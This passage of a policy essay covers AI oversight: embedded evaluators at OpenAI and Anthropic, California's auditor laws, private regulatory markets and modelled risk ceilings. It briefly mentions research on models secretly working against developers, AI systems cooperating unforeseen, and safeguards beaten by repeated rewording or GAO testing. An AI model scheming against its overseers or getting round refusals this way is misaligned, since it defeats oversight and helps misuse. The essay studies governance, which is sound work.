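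This access could improve several inputs in the table, especially incident records and safeguard failure rates. But it excludes customer data, which risk modelers would need to estimate how many people try to misuse the system.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to government examiners working inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Banks, however, do not choose their examiners. Anthropic also says evaluators should be financially independent, but it will pay the consultancy Accenture for embedded evaluations, and the two companies already have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter opposing such ties.

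OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The terms in TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* are narrower than an employee's access:

- **Apollo Research** will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.
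- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. METR had proposed a broader survey.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

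TheZvi welcomed the projects but argued that they fell short of the September promise, partly because none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the terms would make it easy for the company to hide problems. They may hold a grievance, but the published limits on scope and interviews support part of their criticism. OpenAI says its rules balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the assessors' independence.

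Legislators can require outside checks, such as the audits in Illinois's SB 315. The value of these checks depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, and what question the auditor has to answer. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company ran every test in its safety plan without learning whether the results predict harm.

### Separating the builders from the auditors

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. Some wanted developers to build the basic risk model and outside evaluators to challenge or extend it with independent information. But if the companies under review supplied the data for an outside AI risk model, the model would still depend on them, which is also a weakness of the NRC's own reactor models.

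Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as a subject for research, not as a tested solution. Suppose five competent evaluators would estimate a safeguard's failure rate at 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 4%. A developer that could guess these results would choose the evaluator with the lowest estimate. Under random assignment, the expected estimate would be 1.7%, and no evaluator could win the work by being lenient. This would remove an incentive that distorted credit ratings, but each evaluator would still need enough access to produce a sound estimate.

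The participants also supported tiered disclosure, in which the public would see a risk model's general findings and trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and numbers. They thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its raw numbers, which may be more sensitive. For a modelled target, though, somebody outside the company also has to see the numbers, because those numbers determine whether the company meets the target.

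The participants suggested encouraging companies to report incidents by legally protecting disclosures made in good faith. They also wanted an independent body to collect reports, as NASA does for aviation safety, because companies may hesitate to give damaging information directly to a regulator.

Random assignment needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from, and there are few so far. METR is the only one with Anthropic's highest level of access, and OpenAI chose it as well.

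## Could a licensed AI regulator be held to a modelled target?

A government could license a private AI regulator on condition that the modelled risk from its clients stays below a ceiling. The government would then have to decide how likely it is that the regulator's model missed something important, and that judgement would often determine whether the regulator kept its licence. California, the first American state to regulate who may audit AI, passed two laws on the subject in September 2026, and neither contains a numerical limit on risk.

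### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield, a law professor, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first published their proposal in 2019. They think existing approaches to regulating AI fail. Legislators and civil servants cannot write technical rules quickly enough. Industry bodies can, but engineers then end up deciding questions that elected governments ought to decide, such as what counts as unfair discrimination.

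In a regulatory market, the government chooses the outcomes and private regulators work out how to achieve them. To get a licence, a regulator must show that its methods deliver the required outcomes. AI companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulator writes rules, inspects its clients and penalises violations, while the government audits the results and can revoke the licence. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions to check how its AI system treats customers. They don't claim that regulatory markets would suit every problem.

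How well the government can audit a regulator depends on the outcome the government has chosen. One of Hadfield and Clark's examples is the accident rate of self-driving cars, which the government can measure by counting crashes. Suppose it allows one injury crash per million miles. If a regulator's clients drive 50 million miles a year, they should have no more than about 50 injury crashes. If they have 100, the government can be confident within a year that the regulator is failing, and it needs only honest crash reports to know this.

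Another example is the yearly likelihood that someone gains malicious access to a drone's software. The government could hire hackers to try. If 300 attempts all failed, it could be 95% confident that hackers of that skill succeed in at most 1% of attempts. But the yearly likelihood also depends on how many people will attack real drones and how skilled they are, so the government would need a model to estimate it.

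Hadfield and Clark also suggest requiring "high confidence" that an AI model does not help people make biological weapons. One official might take this to mean 90% and another 99.9%, and they could also disagree about whether a clearer explanation of a textbook counts as help. To audit the outcome, the government would have to restate the requirement more precisely, for instance as 95% confidence that the AI model adds no more than 10⁻⁴ to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. The regulator could miss such a modelled target for decades without anyone noticing.

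### What California enacted

An earlier version of California's Senate Bill 813 was much closer to a regulatory market than the final law was. It would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI systems. Each organisation would have needed a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", although the bill's summary gave no figure for this. If a certified system injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.

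Legislators removed these provisions, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A later draft would have required a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but legislators dropped that requirement too.

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency designates independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. Applicants must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency judges their expertise and independence, but the law sets no level of risk that an AI system has to meet.

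The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The grounds it has to consider include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's competence. They do not include harm caused by systems the IVO has assessed. In its annual report, an IVO must summarise its methods and disclose relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to state how risky it found any system.

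Developers do not have to hire an IVO. If they do, they can pay it directly, provided the fee does not depend on the findings. A court hearing a claim for harm may treat the audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may check whether a company's internal controls comply with California law. They cannot review their own earlier work or, for 12 months, assign someone to audit work that person was responsible for at the company. Their reports must cover any failings, how the company should correct them, whether it followed its own safety standards, and the limits of the audit. An auditor could include all this without estimating the probability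 of any harm.

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed nine days after the laws, brought the deadline for the IVO criteria forward from January 2028 to May 2027. Newsom also asked for recommendations on stronger rules, which the agency delivered in November after consulting four outside experts, including Hadfield.

The recommendations would require independent testing throughout a system's development and have the state set baseline standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). IVOs would turn those standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or technical expertise (CalMatters, *Newsom touts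 an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

If legislators adopted all this, California would have compulsory oversight and private organisations that can lose their licences, two important parts of a regulatory market. But an IVO would lose its licence for its own failings as an auditor, not for its clients' failure to achieve an outcome. Neither the governor's announcement nor the CalMatters article mentions a numerical limit on risk. The recommendations have no legal force, and legislators cannot introduce new bills until 7 December.

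### What could the licence require?

A government that wanted to hold private regulators to a target for rare catastrophes could write the licence condition in at least three ways.

Under a ceiling on modelled risk, the regulator would have to show that the modelled probability of its clients' AI systems together causing a catastrophe is below, say, 10⁻⁴ per year. To check this, the government would need to know whether the model includes every important pathway to harm and whether the inputs from developers are accurate.

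A regulator could meet the ceiling without making anyone safer. It could choose favourable values for uncertain inputs. It could drop its riskiest client, which would then take the same risk to another regulator. Or it could split into two companies, each with its own allowance of 10⁻⁴. Applying the ceiling to each client separately would prevent this, but the country's total risk could then grow with every new AI company. The government would first have to choose a national total and divide it up, as aviation regulators did when they divided 10⁻⁷ among 100 failure conditions.

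Under a standard of modelling, the regulator would have to search for pathways to harm in a specified way, record its assumptions, submit the model to outside reviewers and update it after every major release. American nuclear reactor owners already work to a similar standard. The government could enforce the standard without knowing the true risk, but it would need staff who can tell a good model from a bad one. Specialists have not yet agreed on what a good AI risk model looks like.

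A regulator could meet this condition with an excellent model that shows an alarming level of risk, and then do nothing about it. The licence would also have to specify what the regulator must do when the modelled risk is too high. Hadfield and Clark call such rules management-based regulation, because they require firms to assess and manage their risks without specifying the outcome. SB 813 is closest to this approach, although it only requires applicants to describe their methods and does not yet specify which methods are good enough.

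The government could set targets for the parts of the risk model that inspectors can test, such as how often a system's safeguards fail, how long a developer takes to notice misuse, and whether the developer can shut down a system within an hour. It could also check how many serious incidents developers report on time. California's advisers want to shorten the state's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

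China already uses targets like these. According to Hadfield and Clark, its standard for generative AI requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a system should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The system must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second, which an inspector can check in an afternoon.

But passing the test does not make the system safe. If a dangerous request has a 5% chance of getting through each time, someone who rewords it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer, assuming the attempts are independent. A developer could also train its system on the test questions, so the government would have to keep its own questions secret. It would also have to know how much each measured quantity contributes to the total risk, and run enough trials. The US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four chatbots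 in 2026 but ran too few trials to compare them, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports.

Targets for measurable parts are the easiest to enforce, because the regulator can fail them even in a year without a catastrophe. They also leave the most out, because a catastrophe could still begin with something nobody had thought to test, even if the regulator's clients had passed every test.

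### A licensing decision, worked through

In a hypothetical case, the ceiling on the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁴ per year. A regulator applying to renew its licence uses a model to estimate the probability at 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the ceiling. Government analysts find no mistakes in the arithmetic, but they think there is a 5% chance that the model omits a pathway that would add 10⁻² per year, perhaps because AI systems could cooperate in a way the regulator has not considered.

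By the same reasoning that Ord and colleagues applied to flawed arguments, the combined probability is:

5 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.05 × 10⁻² = 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year

This is five and a half times the ceiling, and more than 90% of it comes from the possible omission. The result changes with the analysts' opinion of the model:

| Chance that the model omits the pathway | Combined probability per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
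| 0.1% | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | Meets the ceiling |
| 0.5% | 10⁻⁴ | Just meets it |
| 1% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Misses it |
| 5% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Misses it |

The regulator keeps its licence if the analysts put the chance of an omission at 1 in 200 or less, and loses it if they put it at 1 in 100. Nobody has measured that chance, and a reasonable person could defend either figure. The regulator's lawyers would challenge a refusal that depended on which one the analysts chose. But the government can't avoid the problem by using the regulator's figure alone, because that would assume the chance of an omission is zero.

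If the regulator halved its clients' risk from every pathway in its model, the combined figure would fall only from 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.25 × 10⁻⁴. To get below the ceiling, it would have to persuade the government that the model is complete, or require protections that would also work against pathways nobody has identified.

Waiting would not settle whether the omitted pathway exists either. Even if it does, there is a 95% chance that it will not cause a catastrophe during a five-year licence. Five years without a catastrophe should therefore lower the analysts' probability that the pathway exists from 5% to only about 4.8%. Lowering it to 0.5% would take about 235 years without a catastrophe, and the AI systems would have changed beyond recognition long before then.

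The government could keep a record of omissions instead of guessing how common they are. Suppose it had licensed 40 risk models over several years, and reviewers, rival regulators or real incidents later revealed that six of them lacked a serious pathway. The government would then have a reason to start at a 15% chance of a serious omission in the next model, and both it and the regulator would have evidence to argue from. The 15% would probably be too low, because the record would miss omissions that nobody had found. The record would also give little indication of how dangerous a missing pathway might be.

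### Would safeguards help?

The government could build its own **reference model**, as the NRC did for reactors. In the worked case, this would reduce the doubt only if the government's team was likely to find a pathway the regulator had missed. If the team had a 50% chance of finding such a pathway and found none, the chance of an omission would fall from 5% to about 2.6%, and the combined probability would still be three times the ceiling. The team would need just over a 90% chance of finding the pathway to bring the combined probability down to the ceiling.

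The government could test its team by deleting known pathways from finished models and counting how many the team restored. The team would probably do better on this test than in practice, because the pathways most likely to be missing from every model are the hardest to imagine.

The United States is not ready to build such a model. Its federal centre for testing AI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The US centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. A regulator that lost its licence because of the centre's model could plausibly claim that the reason was political.

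A **prescribed method** would require every regulator to use the same model structure, as airspace monitors do when they calculate collision risk. Two regulators could then no longer get different results just by drawing different event trees. But every regulator would miss any pathway that the prescribed model omitted, and the method could be out of date within months. A compulsory method would also remove much of the reason for having private regulators, since Hadfield and Clark want them to compete by inventing better methods.

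The government could limit this drawback by prescribing a method only for the licence calculation. Regulators could still supervise their clients in other ways and submit a second model of their own. If the second model gave a higher risk estimate than the official one, the government would learn that the official model might underestimate the risk.

A **floor on claimed risk** would stop a regulator from gaining by lowering its estimate beyond a set point, as the capital floor does for banks. Banking regulators based their floor on decades of loan losses, but nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes from which to set a floor for total risk. The government could more easily defend floors for individual safeguards. For example, it could refuse to accept a failure rate lower than the tests support, so that 3,000 tests without a failure would justify a claim of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in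 100,000. It could also refuse to let regulators multiply the failure rates of several safeguards unless someone had tested those safeguards as a group.

These floors would limit how optimistic the inputs could be, but they would not correct for a pathway missing from the model. A developer with unusually good safeguards would also get no credit for them until it had paid for more tests, which seems an acceptable drawback.

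**Random assignment** would stop developers from choosing a lenient regulator. California's advisers recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, according to CalMatters. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, also sees a possible conflict of interest in contracts between evaluators and the companies they evaluate.

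A regulatory market depends on developers being able to choose their regulator. If the state assigned every client, a regulator with faster or cheaper methods would win no extra business and would have less reason to develop them. As a compromise, the state could let a developer choose its regulator but pick a different one at random to recalculate the modelled risk. The developer would then gain little from choosing a regulator for its low estimates. The second regulator might still be lenient with the first if it expected the first to review its work later.

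**Penalties for omissions found later** would give regulators a reason to look for missing pathways. But if only a catastrophe could reveal the omission, the penalty would be too unlikely to have much effect. In the worked case, the pathway has a 5% chance of existing and, if it exists, about a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The expected cost of a $100 million fine would be only about $240,000. After a catastrophe, the regulator would probably be bankrupt anyway, and the fine would compensate almost nobody.

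The penalty would have more effect if people could find omissions before anyone was hurt. The government could pay rival regulators and independent researchers for each serious pathway they found missing from someone else's model. If they had a 50% chance of finding the omitted pathway, the expected cost of the same fine would rise to $2.5 million. The government would also have to reduce the fine for regulators that reported their own omissions, or they would have a reason to hide them.

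SB 813 does not provide for such a scheme. The agency could remove an IVO for misrepresenting its work or for incompetence, but neither ground covers competent auditors who honestly overlook a pathway.

### The case for a modelled target

Supporters can argue that wording such as "high confidence" or "acceptable mitigation" also sets a level of acceptable risk, but lets officials decide case by case how strict that level is.

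A recent example came in 2026, when the federal government restricted the release of several AI models. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staff member complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to show to get approval. He expected officials to keep refusing until they had a standard. With a published ceiling, companies would at least have known what to aim for, although they would still have needed to know which calculations the government would accept.

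California's older law on advanced AI, SB 53, leaves more to the companies. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. This makes sense when companies have most of the expertise, but a company's claims can be accurate even if the risk is higher than voters would accept. With a modelled target, elected officials would set the acceptable level of risk, as Hadfield and Clark want governments to do.

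A common unit would also let officials compare regulators. If one regulator's clients have a modelled risk of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and another's have 9 × 10⁻⁵, officials know which regulator to examine first. If the first regulator's figure doubles after a new release, they can ask which part of the risk model changed. But two teams can get very different figures for the same risk, as they did for the ammonia plant, so the difference may come from the risk models rather than the clients. Supporters can answer that the government could give every regulator the same test case each year to find those whose estimates are unusually optimistic, much as researchers compared banks' estimates for shared loans.

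The best argument for a modelled target may be that it exposes assumptions. In the worked case, the analysts had to state that they saw a 5% chance of a missing pathway. Under a licence written in words, they might have had the same doubt but approved the regulator anyway, because they had no figure to compare it with. Once the 5% is written down, the regulator can challenge it and an outside expert can suggest where to look for the pathway. Opponents can fairly reply that the government could get the same benefit by requiring regulators to publish their models, without making the licence depend on the total.

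### Model shopping

The main danger in a regulatory market is that developers will choose whichever regulator's model makes them look safest. This can happen even if every regulator is honest.

Suppose a developer's true risk is 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, three times a ceiling that applies to each client. Suppose also that about two thirds of regulators' honest estimates fall within a factor of three of the true value (the estimates are log-normal, and one standard deviation is a factor of three). A single regulator then has about a 16% chance of producing an estimate below the ceiling. If the developer can get estimates from five regulators whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one is below the ceiling is 58%. With ten regulators, it is 82%.

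Regulators that happen to have optimistic models would attract the most clients, and the others would lose money until they changed their models or closed. This pressure would be stronger in a more competitive market. Rating agencies worked under similar pressure before the financial crisis.

Hadfield and Clark argue that government oversight would deal with this sort of problem, because a regulator that attracted clients by being lenient would fail to achieve the required outcome and lose its licence. This is convincing for self-driving cars, where competition could improve oversight because a lenient regulator's clients would soon have too many crashes. For a rare catastrophe, the government would have only the regulator's model and perhaps a model of its own, so the most lenient regulator could appear to be the most successful. Competition could therefore weaken oversight when the government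 has to rely on a model instead of counting outcomes.

The government could reduce model shopping by requiring developers to disclose every estimate they obtain, and then averaging the estimates. If it took the geometric mean of all five in the example, the chance of a figure below the ceiling would fall from 58% to about 1%. This assumes that the errors are independent. If all five regulators had overlooked the same pathway, averaging would not correct the error.

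### Unearned assurance

A modelled target could also make people more confident than the evidence justifies. A company could advertise that a licensed regulator had put its risk below 1 in 10,000 per year, and customers, investors and judges might treat this as a measurement. The early version of SB 813 would have increased that danger, because certification would have protected developers in court. If certification had depended on a modelled figure, a developer could have gained that protection from an estimate nobody could check. Under the final law, the agency must state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but a court can still take an audit into account.

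Supporters can reply that any licence reassures the public, that one without a number can mislead people just as badly, and that a number is easier to criticise than a vague promise. These points are fair, but a number below the ceiling is also easier to quote than the doubts about it. The government could require regulators to publish the doubts alongside the number. In the worked case, the notice would give the risk as 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year if the model is complete, and 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ after allowing for a 5% chance that it is not.
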